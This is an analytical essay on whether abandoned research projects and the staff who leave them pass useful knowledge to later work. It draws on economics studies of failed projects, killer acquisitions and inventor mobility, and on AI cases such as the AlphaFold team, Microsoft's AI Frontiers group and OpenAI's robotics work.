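The evidence on whether companies learn from their own failed projects is less encouraging than one might expect, given that they have all the records and should find these projects easier to learn from than a competitor's. *The dynamics of abandoned innovation activities* (Love, Roper and Vahter, 2023) covers Spanish manufacturers from 2008 to 2016. It uses a yearly government survey that asks whether a firm has abandoned any innovation projects in the past three years. Unusually, the survey distinguishes ideas that firms dropped at the planning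 stage from projects they abandoned after work had begun.

About a quarter of firms had abandoned a project. Love and colleagues matched each of these firms with two that hadn't but were similar in size, productivity, past innovation and whether they did research. Three years later, 67% of the firms that had abandoned projects had introduced a new or improved product, compared with 58% of the matched firms.

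The benefit was larger for firms that had also abandoned projects in an earlier survey period. Among them, recent abandonment was associated with an increase of 11 percentage points in the share introducing new products, compared with about 4 points among firms abandoning projects for the first time. The difference may reflect learning through practice, but Love and colleagues found that nearly all of the benefit came from ideas dropped at the planning stage. For firms with experience of abandonment, recently dropping an idea at that stage was associated with an increase of 14.5 points. Abandoning a project after it had begun had no measurable benefit, with or without earlier experience.

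They interpret this to mean that these firms became better at recognising weak ideas before spending much on them, but learned little from projects that failed later. They suggest that managers who have committed money and reputation to a project tend to keep it going too long and then blame its failure on bad luck. They cite a similar pattern in a study of heart surgeons, who learned little from their own failures but did learn from those of their colleagues.

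The survey results may not show that firms learn from abandoned projects, because the survey records whether a firm abandoned anything but not how many ideas it had. Firms with more ideas will both drop more of them and launch more products, even if they learn nothing from the ones they drop. Love and colleagues warn against treating their estimates as necessarily causal.

The finding about late failures also rests on limited data. Only 636 observations came from firms whose earlier abandonments were all late. For these firms, recent abandonment of any kind was associated with a 5.6-point increase in product innovation (standard error 5.9). That is compatible with no effect, but also with one as large as the 10.5 points for firms whose earlier abandonments were all early. A separate test in the paper finds that the two groups differ, but errors this large leave room for doubt.

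One result suggests that late failures may also teach something to firms that are already good at choosing projects. Among firms with earlier experience of both kinds of abandonment, recent abandonment went with a rise of about 5 percentage points in the share of sales from products new to the market, the largest such effect in the study.

The studies measure different things, so they don't establish that Krieger's drug companies learned from late failures while the Spanish manufacturers did not. Krieger observed companies reacting to a competitor's result, which requires only that they notice it and change their minds about one project. Love and colleagues looked for a general improvement in innovation several years later, a much more demanding test. A trial also ends with a fairly clear measurement of whether a drug worked, whereas a manufacturer that abandons a half-built product may never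 find out whether the problem was the design, the budget or the market.

AI research projects probably fall between the two. Benchmark scores make many of their failures easier to measure than a manufacturer's. But a large training run can go wrong for several reasons at once, and a team that has moved on to the next model may not go back to find out which one mattered.

### Projects bought in order to be shut down

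The owners of the projects discussed so far wanted them to succeed, but a company sometimes abandons a project because it might succeed. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) examines cases in which an established drug company bought a smaller one and shut down a project that threatened the buyer's products.

Their main example is Questcor, whose product Acthar gave it a US monopoly on a certain type of hormone drug. In 2013 Questcor bought the US rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and did not develop it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, argued that the purchase had removed an emerging challenge to the monopoly.

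Cunningham and colleagues followed more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies. Some projects were bought by a company that had a drug for the same condition that worked in the same way. After the purchase, these overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely to show any development activity than projects bought by companies without such a drug. Before it, the two groups had developed at about the same pace. The decline was concentrated in markets with few competing drugs, where the buyer had the most to lose.

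From this they estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were intended to shut a project down, or about 46 to 63 a year. Motive is hard to observe, but the sizes of the deals offer some evidence of it. Purchases of overlapping projects cluster just below the value at which a deal has to go to the FTC for review. Companies launched 1.8% of the drugs acquired just below this threshold, compared with 9.1% of those just above it.

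A drug company that buys a project and shuts it down might still use its chemistry elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues checked whether buyers' new drugs became chemically more similar to the drugs they had bought, and found practically no change. Buyers did not cite the acquired patents more often either, and only 22% of the inventors went on to work for the buyer.

These tests can't exclude every form of reuse. For example, a buyer might have learned from the acquired trial data which doses to avoid, and this would not show up in shared chemical fragments or citations. But the tests show that a company can pay for a project, own everything it produced and make no visible use of it. This is the clearest reason to doubt that all of the 70% of startup patents that found a buyer went on to contribute to something.

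The result may not carry over well to AI. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the technology behind a drug is closely tied to that drug, and that buying a company for its technology or its staff is more common in the tech industry. A buyer that shuts down a competing chatbot could still use its data, its training code and its engineers on another model.

### When reuse is likely

A 9% fall in citations, a 70% sale rate and a 109% rise in cancellations measure different events, so they can't be averaged, and turning them into a reuse rate for AI takes further assumptions. They are more useful for judging which abandoned projects are likely to matter.

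How often a failed project's knowledge is used again seems to depend most on why the project failed. The departed disk-drive makers had patents about as good as anyone else's, and other firms went on citing them. Many of the departed makers had probably failed for commercial reasons. When the product itself failed, as with the drugs that Chiou and colleagues studied, later inventors still drew on the work, but less than they did for successful drugs. An AI project that loses its budget while its method is working should therefore leave more for others to build on than one whose method worked less well than hoped.

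Reuse also depends on how well outsiders can use the knowledge without the original team. Hoetker and Agarwal's results suggest that outsiders struggle most with inventions that large teams built on years of in-house work. Modern frontier models fit this description fairly well. A new type of network layer, described in a paper with code, is much easier to reuse than a training system that only makes sense inside the company that wrote it.

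If the owner stays in business, however, the template survives, and in-house reuse should suffer much less than the disk-drive figures imply. But reuse depends on more than access to the old work. The Spanish manufacturers had full access to their own late failures and apparently gained little from them.

A negative result is used again only if others hear about it, trust it and are working on something very similar. Drug companies responded about six times as strongly when a failed project involved both the same disease and the same technology as their own as when it involved only the same technology. In AI, these conditions are most likely to hold within a single laboratory, or between laboratories that publish their failures or hire each other's staff.

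The two kinds of reuse also seem to happen at different speeds. Most of the response to a closely related drug failure came within six months, while interest in the failed drug's own chemistry fell at first and took years to return. If AI is similar, a failure that becomes public would redirect other projects almost at once, but the useful parts of the abandoned work might not appear in a new system until much later. A study that looked for reuse only in the first year or two would then miss much of it.

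## Where do the people go when a project closes, and what do they carry?

When a project closes, its staff take their tacit knowledge with them. An engineer who has run hundreds of training experiments can often tell within hours that a new one is going wrong, but may struggle to explain how they know.

Some tacit knowledge is useful only while a team stays together. Long-standing colleagues know who is good at what, how to divide a problem and whose warnings to take seriously. Economists call this *team-specific human capital*, and it loses its value when the team splits up, even if every member finds a good job. Other know-how is useful only at one employer, such as familiarity with its internal software. A laboratory that reassigns a project's staff therefore keeps more know-how than a competitor could get by hiring a few of them.

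The best measurements of these losses come from outside AI. Patents name their inventors, so economists can follow inventors from job to job and see how much they produce after an employer fails.

### What a team loses when it splits up

*Teams and Bankruptcy* (Baghai, Silva and Ye, 2024) follows US inventors whose employers went bankrupt between 1980 and 2015. The sample covers 588 listed and 363 private companies. It includes every inventor who was at the company in any of the three years before the bankruptcy filing, so it doesn't miss people who saw trouble coming and left early. The comparison group is inventors whose employers had not yet gone bankrupt.

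On average, inventors filed only about 4% fewer patents after the bankruptcy than before it. The drop reached about 6% in the third year, and after that it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Bankruptcy disrupted teams more. Before a bankruptcy, an inventor had roughly a 60% chance of still working with at least three quarters of the colleagues they had invented with four years earlier. The chance was about 40% in the year of the filing and the year after. By the second year, inventors had formed new teams that were as stable as the old ones.

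Baghai and colleagues then checked whether inventors who relied on their coworkers lost more. They scored each inventor from 0 to 1 by the share of their patents produced with others at the bankrupt company. Inventors who scored 0 had no clear drop in output. Compared with them, inventors who scored 1 had a 6% larger fall in patents and a 10% larger fall in citations per patent. The difference lasted for about five years.

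These figures cover only people who went on patenting, and many did not. About 73% of the inventors were still active a year after the bankruptcy, and about half after five years. Some would have stopped anyway, since the average career in the sample lasted 15 years. But two years after the bankruptcy, inventors who had always worked with colleagues were 12 percentage points less likely to be active than those who never had.

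A rough calculation combines the two effects. About two thirds of all the inventors were active after two years. If the average inventor was halfway between never and always working with colleagues, about 73% of those who never did and 61% of those who always did were active. If the 61% also filed 6% fewer patents each, output per original inventor would be about a fifth lower in the team group than in the solo group. Most of this gap would come from people who stopped inventing altogether.

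Companies don't go bankrupt at random, so some of the loss could have other causes. An outdated product line probably isn't one of them, because the results hold when Baghai and colleagues compare inventors at the same company in the same year. The team inventors had also been at least as productive as their colleagues, so they weren't weaker inventors. But they may have found it harder to move to another city, or depended more on the company's equipment. The data also can't distinguish an inventor who has stopped inventing from one whose new employer keeps its inventions secret, which would be a serious problem in a similar study of AI researchers.

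It is hard to say whether AI teams would lose more or less. The average US patent had 2.6 inventors in 2015, while building a frontier model can take hundreds of people. A large team has more shared know-how to lose, as Hoetker and Agarwal's disk-drive results suggest, but it may also depend less on any one member.

When the bankrupt company was liquidated, team inventors lost roughly twice as much output as the average for their group. When another operating company bought it, they had no extra loss. A sale protects a team only if the buyer has a use for it. Most buyers of bankrupt firms presumably want a working business, whereas the buyers in the killer acquisitions described in the previous section wanted to end a competing project, and only 22% of the inventors worked for them afterward.

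Colleagues can also regroup without a buyer. Two inventors were more likely to move to the same new employer if they had produced a larger share of their patents together. A rise of one standard deviation in that share roughly doubled the chance. Baghai and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier study of inventors whose co-inventor had died, which found output still 15% lower eight years later. Bankruptcy probably does less harm because former colleagues can work together again if somebody is hiring. If a pause closed every similar project at once, there might be nobody hiring.

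### What the new employer gains

Displaced inventors can have large effects where they go next. *Inventors' Coworker Networks and Innovation* (Di Addario, Feng and Serafinelli, 2024) matches European patent applications to Italian social security records from 1987 to 2008. It covers the centre and north-east of Italy, where many small manufacturers work in specialised clusters.

A firm that patents more after hiring an inventor may have been planning to expand its research anyway. To get around this, Di Addario and colleagues used closures at other firms. They call a firm "connected" to an inventor if one of its employees had worked with that person in the previous five years. When the inventor's workplace closes, the connected firm gains a better chance of recruiting them, for reasons unrelated to its own plans. In the data, 633 firms had such a chance.

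The firms increased their hiring of connected inventors in the year of the closure, while their hiring of other inventors didn't change. Over five years, they filed an average of 0.096 more patent applications a year than they otherwise would have. That is a large increase for this sample, in which 90% of firms never filed any and the average was 0.038 a year.

Most of the connected firms did not hire a displaced inventor, so the effect of an actual hire should be larger. Di Addario and colleagues estimate it at about 0.6 extra applications a year. When they counted only applications that did not name the new inventor, the increase was 0.325.

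The smaller figure, for the other employees, is better evidence of a spillover. An inventor's own patents at a new firm may replace those they would have filed at the old one, without adding to the total. It is harder to explain why the other employees became more inventive unless they learned something from the newcomer, although the newcomer may also have freed some of their time by sharing the work.

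The estimate of 0.6 holds only if closures affected patenting solely through hiring, and there is some reason to doubt that. The closures led to about 5 extra hires per 100 firms in the first year, but nearly 10 extra applications per 100 firms in each of the five years. Later hires may explain part of the gap. Displaced inventors may also have advised old colleagues without joining them, which would make the benefit of each hire smaller than estimated. A general boost to local business is a less likely explanation, because firms in the same area and industry with no connection to the inventor showed no significant gain.

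The Italian gains and the American losses can both be true, because a firm's gain includes everything the inventor would have produced at the old workplace. For technology as a whole, the effect of a closure is what the inventors' new colleagues learn minus the fall in the inventors' own output. Neither study measures both, and it isn't clear which is larger. Di Addario and colleagues left out closures in which half or more of the workers moved to the same firm, since these were probably mergers or spin-offs. The gains they found therefore come mostly from people who had scattered to different firms.

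About two thirds of the inventors these firms hired had worked with someone already on staff. Di Addario and colleagues put the usual share for all workers at 10% to 15%. If AI researchers find jobs the same way, know-how from a closed project will mostly go to labs where its former members already work.

But neither study shows that anyone reused knowledge from a closed project. Both measure how productive people are afterwards, and a good researcher is useful to a new employer even if the last project taught them nothing. In the American data, output fell less for inventors who switched to a different field of technology after a bankruptcy than for those who stayed in their field, though perhaps only because adaptable people are more willing to switch. Much of what displaced inventors bring seems to be general ability. For forecasting, only what they learned from the project counts as a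 spillover, and that may be a small part of what they later contribute.

### Ideas that leave because the employer doesn't want them

Some people leave before a project closes. In *Entrepreneurial Spillovers from Corporate R&D*, Babina and Howell (2024) used US census records to show that after a company raises its research spending, more of its employees leave to help found startups. These employees apparently take ideas that the company had little use for.

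The working-paper version covers listed companies in 31 states between 1990 and 2005. Babina and Howell compared each company's years of higher spending with its years of lower spending, so lasting differences between companies such as Google and Walmart don't affect the result. They counted someone as part of a founding team if, within three years, that person was among the five highest-paid people at a new firm.

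Normally about 1.3% of employees left to found a startup. Doubling research spending raised that rate by 8.4%, to about 1.4%, or roughly one extra person per thousand employees. Moves to established firms were far more common, at 26%, but didn't noticeably increase with research spending, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a rise of more than about 3%. Babina and Howell compared above-median with below-median changes in research spending and attributed 8,291 startups to the larger increases, or 7.7% of all the employee-founded startups in their data.

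A new technology could have encouraged both research and startups, so Babina and Howell checked their result using the changes in tax credits that Bloom and colleagues had used to study spillovers. The estimated effect of research on startups was about five times as large as with their first method. They suggest that the kind of research that responds to tax credits may be more likely to produce startups. That could be right, but because the two estimates differ so much, the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

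The ideas themselves couldn't be observed, so the explanation that founders take ideas their employers don't want rests on indirect evidence. The startups were more likely to be outside the parent company's industry, where the parent would have had less use for the idea. Parent companies rarely invested in the startups or bought them. Research that led to patents did not lead to more startups, which suggests that companies keep the ideas they value.

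An idea that a company declines to develop is much like an abandoned project, though the company may have spent very little on it. These results therefore suggest that some abandoned ideas survive through employees who believe in them, and that the resulting product may be in a field where nobody tracking the original project would look.

The pattern may not fit AI so well, because people who leave AI companies often join or start a direct competitor. The founders of Character.AI left Google to build a chatbot, and Google was soon selling one too.

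Bahoo-Torodi, Fontana and Malerba (2026), in *Pre-entry experience and the heterogeneity in startup performance*, examined all US AI startups that entered the industry between 1980 and 2014. Startups whose founders came from AI firms, universities, or the industry's suppliers and customers were less likely to fail than those whose founders had no related experience, and more likely to be bought or to list on the stock market. Among founders with related experience outside AI firms, former employees of suppliers accounted for the better survival rate.

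This suggests that founders bring something useful from their previous jobs, but a startup can survive without making AI more capable. People hired by AI firms may also be better founders for reasons unrelated to what they learned there. The data end in 2014, well before current language models. Bahoo-Torodi and colleagues also classify founders by where they had worked, not by whether their last project had been abandoned.

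### AlphaFold

A laboratory that ends a project can keep the people who worked on it, as OpenAI did when it moved its robotics researchers to other work. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Google DeepMind had dissolved the team behind AlphaFold, a system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. The company kept most of the team's members.

Most of the original AlphaFold paper's authors had moved to other teams over the previous year, according to 凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026), a Chinese-language account of a newspaper report. DeepMind confirmed that they had gone to Gemini-based projects and to work on enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics. Others had joined Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company also owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Nearly a quarter of the paper's full-time DeepMind authors had left the company.

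That is not a mass departure compared with Babina and Howell's sample of US companies, where about 26% of employees moved to another established firm within three years, though the sample includes every kind of worker. The timing of the moves is also unclear. A DeepMind spokesperson told Scientific American that many of them had happened more than a year earlier (Randolph, *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*). As with Character.AI, a study that started from the announcement would have missed many of the people who moved.

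What researchers could reuse depended on where they went. Those who moved to Isomorphic Labs or into enzyme design could apply much of what they had learned about proteins. Those who joined a Gemini project probably benefited mostly from their general machine learning skills.

The best-known departure, John Jumper's, is harder to interpret. Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, announced in June 2026 that he was leaving DeepMind for Anthropic after nearly nine years (Constantin, 2026, *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*). Two other members of the AlphaFold team, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, went too. An anonymous DeepMind employee described all three as key people whose departure had shaken the company.

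Three close colleagues moved together, as Baghai and colleagues' results would predict. But earlier in 2026, Jumper and Adler had joined a group at Google that was trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in AI coding. What they learned there may well be worth more to Anthropic than what they knew about proteins, so it would be a mistake to credit AlphaFold with everything the three go on to build.

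The closure itself probably did the field little harm. AlphaFold had largely done what DeepMind built it to do, and its public database and prediction server remain available. Researchers elsewhere had already reproduced and extended much of the work. John Moult, a co-founder of the contest that established AlphaFold's success, told Randolph that the decision was "not surprising". DeepMind had picked a problem with a clear test of success and passed that test.

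AlphaFold is therefore a completed project, and it is better evidence of where people go than of how much a failed project contributes. There may still have been a loss that nobody can see. Many proteins change shape as they work, and researchers still struggle to predict those changes. A team with eight years of shared experience might have been the right one to work on that problem.

### AI Frontiers

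Microsoft's AI Frontiers group had a less comfortable end. The only source used here is John Langford, one of its founders, who left after a disagreement about research strategy, so this is one side of the story. In *The End of AI Frontiers* (2026), Langford writes that he and others set up the group inside Microsoft Research in 2023 because individual researchers could no longer keep up with larger, better-organised teams. The group had about fifty people.

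In early September 2026, Microsoft moved the group into Microsoft AI, a much larger division. Langford concedes that the merger could have made sense, since each side was ahead in some areas. But he describes the division's leaders, who had come from the startup Inflection, as committed to building bigger models and uninterested in research. He found places for his staff as best he could and left. He writes that the group's other founding leaders seem to have reached the same conclusion.

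Microsoft AI's leaders would no doubt describe their strategy differently. Langford accepts that bigger models are better and that the returns to scale are more predictable than the returns to research, but he disputes that this leaves no room for new methods.

If his account is right, the group's written work has survived better than its team. AI Frontiers had released AutoGen, a framework for coordinating AI agents, and Fara, an agent that operates a computer, and had published papers on new ways to train and design models. It also kept its code, including a tested system for training small models from scratch, in a repository open to all of Microsoft Research. This is valuable because such systems take a lot of work to build. Langford knew of three other attempts to build one that had not been shared this way.

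One of the group's ideas may already be useful to a competitor. The Full Bandwidth Transformer changes the standard language-model design to make a model more powerful by feeding some of its internal results back into it. Langford cites experiments by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, which suggest that a variant could match a model twice its size. He could not get Microsoft AI to use the group's innovations or even seriously consider them. The idea's future evidently doesn't depend on AI Frontiers, and the group's work may have made only a modest difference if ByteDance would have found the variant anyway.

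A merger on an organisation chart is therefore much weaker evidence of reuse than OpenAI's transfer of its browser's features into ChatGPT, because the new managers may keep the staff and drop the research. The case also suggests that people carry opinions as well as skills from job to job. According to Langford, a research programme ended because leaders who had come from another company brought with them a view of which research was worth doing.

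### Character.AI

Character.AI's founders returned to Google in 2024, but the company kept the chatbot platform and its users. After going bankrupt in 2026, it put the platform up for sale.

By then one of the founders, Noam Shazeer, had moved again, leaving Google for OpenAI in June 2026, a day before Jumper's move became public, as Constantin notes. Google still has whatever its licence covered and whatever its staff learned from him, but OpenAI now has the benefit of his judgement.

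For a forecast of AI capabilities, where Character.AI's founders go probably matters more than who buys its platform. The buyer gets a working product and its customers, but not the people who started it.

Moves like these make the news because the people are famous. Journalists rarely report where an ordinary engineer goes after a project closes, although that engineer may be the one who knows why a training run kept failing. Famous researchers also get more job offers and can more easily bring colleagues with them, so a list of reported moves probably exaggerates how often AI staff change companies and how often they move as a group.

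### What contracts and the law allow people to take

An employment contract may include a *non-compete clause*, which bars someone from joining or starting a competitor for a set period after they leave. US states differ widely in how far their courts enforce these clauses. On the scale that Baghai and colleagues use, California scores zero, meaning no enforcement, and Florida scores nine, the maximum.

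In the bankruptcy data, teams broke up more often in states that strongly enforced noncompete clauses, although enforcement could in principle hold a team together by leaving its members with nowhere else to go. In those states, inventors who had relied on colleagues also lost more of their output, and pairs of inventors were less likely to move to the same new employer. This is probably because a competitor is often the only company with a use for the whole team, and the clause prevents them from joining it.

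OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California, where non-compete clauses are generally unenforceable, so their researchers can usually move to a competitor together. That should make the loss from teams breaking up smaller than the average in Baghai and colleagues' sample, which includes many states where these clauses are easier to enforce. Google DeepMind is based in London, where courts can enforce a non-compete clause they consider reasonable.

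Under trade-secret law, which also applies in California, a researcher who changes jobs may take general skill and experience but not confidential code, data or model weights. The new employer may therefore get someone who remembers that a method failed but doesn't have the records that would show why, though remembering the failure could still save months of work.

In the United States, even the knowledge that something doesn't work can count as a trade secret. This protection is much harder to enforce than a ban on copying files, because a former employer would have to show why a competitor never ran a particular experiment.

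## Which abandoned AI research lines later produced capabilities?

Several lines of AI research lost their funding and later seemed to come back. Sometimes later researchers built on the old work, and sometimes they reached the same goal with a different method. A forecaster who counts both as capability spillovers will overestimate how much abandoned projects contribute.

We can't tell from famous comebacks how often abandoned AI research later produces capabilities, because people write histories of the ideas that succeeded. Japan's Fifth Generation project and the specialised Lisp computers are useful counterexamples, since neither returned in anything like its original form.

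### Neural networks

A neural network is a program made of simple connected units. It learns by adjusting the strengths, or weights, of its connections. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built an early version, the perceptron, with US Navy funding. The perceptron changed its weights after each wrong answer until it could sort simple patterns.

Funding fell around 1970. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights can't learn some very simple distinctions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. A network with more layers can make these distinctions, but nobody had a good way to train one, and Minsky and Papert guessed that adding layers would be fruitless.

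Historians disagree about how much the book mattered. The popular story is that it ended neural network research, but the sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved, argued in 1996 that the research never stopped completely. In his account, the proofs came to look decisive largely because a rival approach, programming computers with explicit symbols and rules, was already winning the debate and the funding.

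The missing training method was *backpropagation*, which works backwards from a network's error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. Seppo Linnainmaa published the core of the method in 1970, in work on rounding errors, and Paul Werbos developed it in a 1974 thesis. It became widely known only in 1986, through a paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. By 1989 Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs was using it to train networks to read handwritten postcodes.

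Interest fell again in the 1990s, when other learning methods gave similar results and were easier to train and analyse. A few groups carried on, including Hinton's in Toronto, which a Canadian research institute supported from 2004. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won a contest in recognising objects in photographs. The correct label was missing from their network's top five guesses for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Their network was similar in design to LeCun's but much larger, and they trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs using two graphics cards made for video games.

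Seventeen years passed between Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) and the 1986 paper on backpropagation, and 23 between LeCun's 1989 postcode reader and the 2012 ImageNet contest. The later neural networks clearly reused the earlier methods, so this is a capability spillover, probably the largest in the history of AI.

The effect of losing any particular contributor is harder to judge. Several people found backpropagation independently, so losing one of them would probably have changed little. Credit is still disputed. Jürgen Schmidhuber, another neural network pioneer, argues that the usual story neglects Linnainmaa and Soviet research from the 1960s. Losing every group that kept working on neural networks through the 1990s might have delayed the field by years, but by 2012 somebody would have had reason to try again because the photographs and graphics cards were available.

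The case is also a slightly odd example of abandonment, because the work continued at a small scale after funders and most researchers left. That is probably why so much of it survived.

### The US speech programme and statistical methods

In 1971 the US defence research agency now called DARPA began a five-year, roughly $15 million programme to build computers that could understand spoken sentences. The target was a vocabulary of about 1,000 words with less than 10% error. Most teams wrote programs that combined hand-written knowledge about sounds, grammar and the subject under discussion.

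The most successful system, Harpy, was simpler. Bruce Lowerre, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, stored every acceptable sentence as a path through one large network. Harpy compared the incoming sound with many paths at once and kept only the most promising, a technique now called *beam search*. It handled 1,011 words and correctly interpreted about 95% of its test sentences. A strict grammar made this much easier by leaving only a few dozen possible words at each point.

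Accounts of how the programme ended differ. Daniel Crevier wrote in his 1993 history of AI that DARPA felt misled about what the systems could do and cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year in 1974. The more common account is that the programme ran until 1976 and nominally met its target, and that DARPA then turned down a proposed successor. The disagreement is partly over whether success with such a restricted grammar should count.

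Statistical methods took over. A *hidden Markov model* treats speech as the output of a series of states that nobody can observe directly, such as the parts of a word. It estimates from recordings how likely each state is to produce a given sound and to lead to each of the other states. James Baker, another Carnegie Mellon student, built a speech system called Dragon around this idea, and Lowerre drew on it for Harpy. Baker then went to IBM, where Frederick Jelinek's group was developing similar methods with the company's own money. In 1982 he co-founded Dragon Systems, which later sold dictation software.

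DARPA resumed funding speech research in 1984, eight years after the programme ended. By 1988 Kai-Fu Lee at Carnegie Mellon had built Sphinx, which recognised continuous speech from people it had not heard before. Lee's supervisor, Raj Reddy, had led the university's work in the 1970s.

Statistical speech recognition would probably have arrived without DARPA's programme, because IBM did not depend on it and the underlying mathematics dated from the 1960s. But the programme trained some of the people who made the new methods work, and it produced a search technique that programmers still use with language models. If the programme did meet its target, it was closer to a completed project than a failed one, and it would be less surprising that this much of its work survived.

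### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started a ten-year project to build a new kind of computer based on *logic programming*, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the machine works out what follows from them. Each computer would have many processors reasoning at the same time. The planners hoped that such computers would eventually converse with people and translate between languages.

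The project spent about ¥54 billion. It produced working machines, the largest with 512 processors, and a programming language for them. But ordinary computers became faster and cheaper every year, so few customers wanted specialized ones. The project also failed to produce the conversation and translation abilities its planners had hoped for. In 1992 the ministry offered the project's software free to anyone.

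Some knowledge of parallel logic programming survived in universities and in the Japanese electronics companies that had lent engineers to the Fifth Generation project. Participants writing in *Communications of the ACM* in 1993 mostly defended the project as research, while the press tended to judge it by its early promises and call it a failure. Both views can be right, since a project can train good engineers and answer scientific questions without leading to its intended product.

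About thirty years after the Fifth Generation project ended, computers learned to translate well and hold a conversation. They did so with neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, and logic programming, the project's approach, played almost no part. Today's language models would probably look much the same without the project.

The largest effect of Japan's Fifth Generation project may have been on other countries. Fear of Japanese competition helped win support for new research programmes in the United States, Britain and Europe, including the American programme that funded speech recognition from 1984. This contribution came from the project's announcement and did not depend on what its engineers learned.

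### Lisp computers

Lisp was the main programming language of American AI research for decades, but the computers of the 1970s ran it slowly, partly because a Lisp program has to keep checking what kind of data it is handling. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed a computer whose circuits did this checking, using a few extra bits stored alongside each piece of data. Around 1980, they and their colleagues set up two companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., to sell such machines.

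The Lisp machine market collapsed in 1987. General-purpose workstations, which cost much less, had become fast enough to run Lisp, and demand was also weakening for the expert systems that many customers were building. Symbolics went bankrupt in 1993.

Some software ideas from Lisp machines survived in programming tools and in techniques for reclaiming unused memory. Richard Stallman, a programmer at MIT, started the GNU project partly because he was angry that Lisp machine companies had hired away most of his laboratory's programmers and stopped sharing code. GNU's free software now runs on most of the computers that train AI models, but the link is probably too indirect to count as a spillover from Lisp hardware.

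Specialised AI computers came back after the Lisp machine market collapsed. Google began using its own AI chip in its data centres 28 years later, in 2015. It designed the chip to multiply large grids of numbers for neural networks, so the chip did not need circuits for checking Lisp data. Google would have had the same reason to make it if nobody had ever built a Lisp machine.

### OpenAI's robot hand

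OpenAI gave up on robotics twice. In 2016, a few months after its founding, it set a goal of having a robot do basic housework, according to *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (宋, 2026), a Chinese-language history of the effort. Robots are slow and break easily, so the team mostly trained its systems in simulation, where thousands of attempts can run at once.

A controller that works in simulation may fail on a real machine because a simulation never matches the real world exactly. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes *automatic domain randomization*, which generates simulated environments that differ in their physical details and get steadily harder. A controller that can handle a wide range of friction and weight is more likely to handle a real cube. The team's controller also had a memory, which it appeared to use to adapt to the particular conditions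 it met during an attempt.

The resulting system turned the faces of a Rubik's Cube with a five-fingered robot hand. It had practised for the equivalent of 13,000 years, and the best version succeeded between 20% and 60% of the time, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*. The system could recover when researchers tied some of the hand's fingers together or put a glove on it.

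OpenAI decided in October 2020 to stop its robotics project. Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had led the team, revealed this in *What could make AI conscious?*, a 2021 interview with Weights & Biases. The main problem was a lack of data. Language models could learn from enormous amounts of existing text, a stage known as pre-training, but nothing similar existed for robots. Zaremba had come to think that pre-training made intelligence about a hundred times cheaper, but he still believed in the team's approach and thought a robotics company would have continued. The project therefore ended without its method clearly failing, because OpenAI had found a better use for the people and money.

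Some of what survived is visible in published work. The team had released simulation software and a learning method called Hindsight Experience Replay, which treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt at whatever the robot did achieve. Researchers elsewhere also took up its approach to simulation. *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023), which proposes another way to widen the range of simulated conditions automatically, cites both the Rubik's Cube paper and OpenAI Gym, a toolkit for training and testing learning systems. Two of the toolkit's seven authors also worked on the robot hand. A citation is weak evidence of influence, but the Rubik's Cube paper at least applied the same method to the same problem.

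The people are easier to trace. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) lists 58 authors, including eight of the 18 from the Rubik's Cube paper. It introduced Codex, a language model that writes computer programs and powered GitHub's coding assistant. Two of the eight, Jerry Tworek and Qiming Yuan, are listed second and fourth.

Zaremba said that robotics had given OpenAI "plenty of insights for other projects", but didn't name them. The author lists show that skilled people moved, but not what they brought with them. Codex started from GPT-3, which other teams had built, and learned from public code, so it would probably have existed in some form without the robot hand. Codex may have arrived sooner because OpenAI closed the robotics team and freed its staff. If so, the benefit came from ending the project and would not count as knowledge reuse.

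### The second attempt

OpenAI was hiring for robotics again by June 2024. *OpenAI Revives Robotics Projects Following 2021 Shutdown* (Wodecki, 2024) reported that the job advertisements described training models that handle language and other kinds of data, to give new abilities to "our partners' robots". The main partner was Figure, a startup that makes humanoid robots. Figure ended the arrangement in February 2025, and OpenAI continued its robotics work alone.

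In the 2021 interview, Zaremba suggested two ways to get past the shortage of data. One was to hire many people to operate robots by hand and record a million examples for a model to copy. The other was to train powerful video models, which would learn how objects move and might then need much less robot data.

OpenAI went on to try both. Starting in February 2025, it built a laboratory in San Francisco where about 100 people collected robot data in three shifts, according to 凤凰网科技's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026), which cites Business Insider. It pursued the video route through the research behind Sora. When the app closed, the company told Axios that its researchers would keep simulating the physical world to advance robotics (*OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, 2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,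 later said the robotics team had grown out of this research.

OpenAI's second robotics team seems to have built on a negative result from its first. The original team found that a shortage of robot data was holding it back, and its successor was organised around that problem. But the shortage was well known, and other companies were also paying people to collect robot data, so OpenAI might have made the same plans without its earlier experience.

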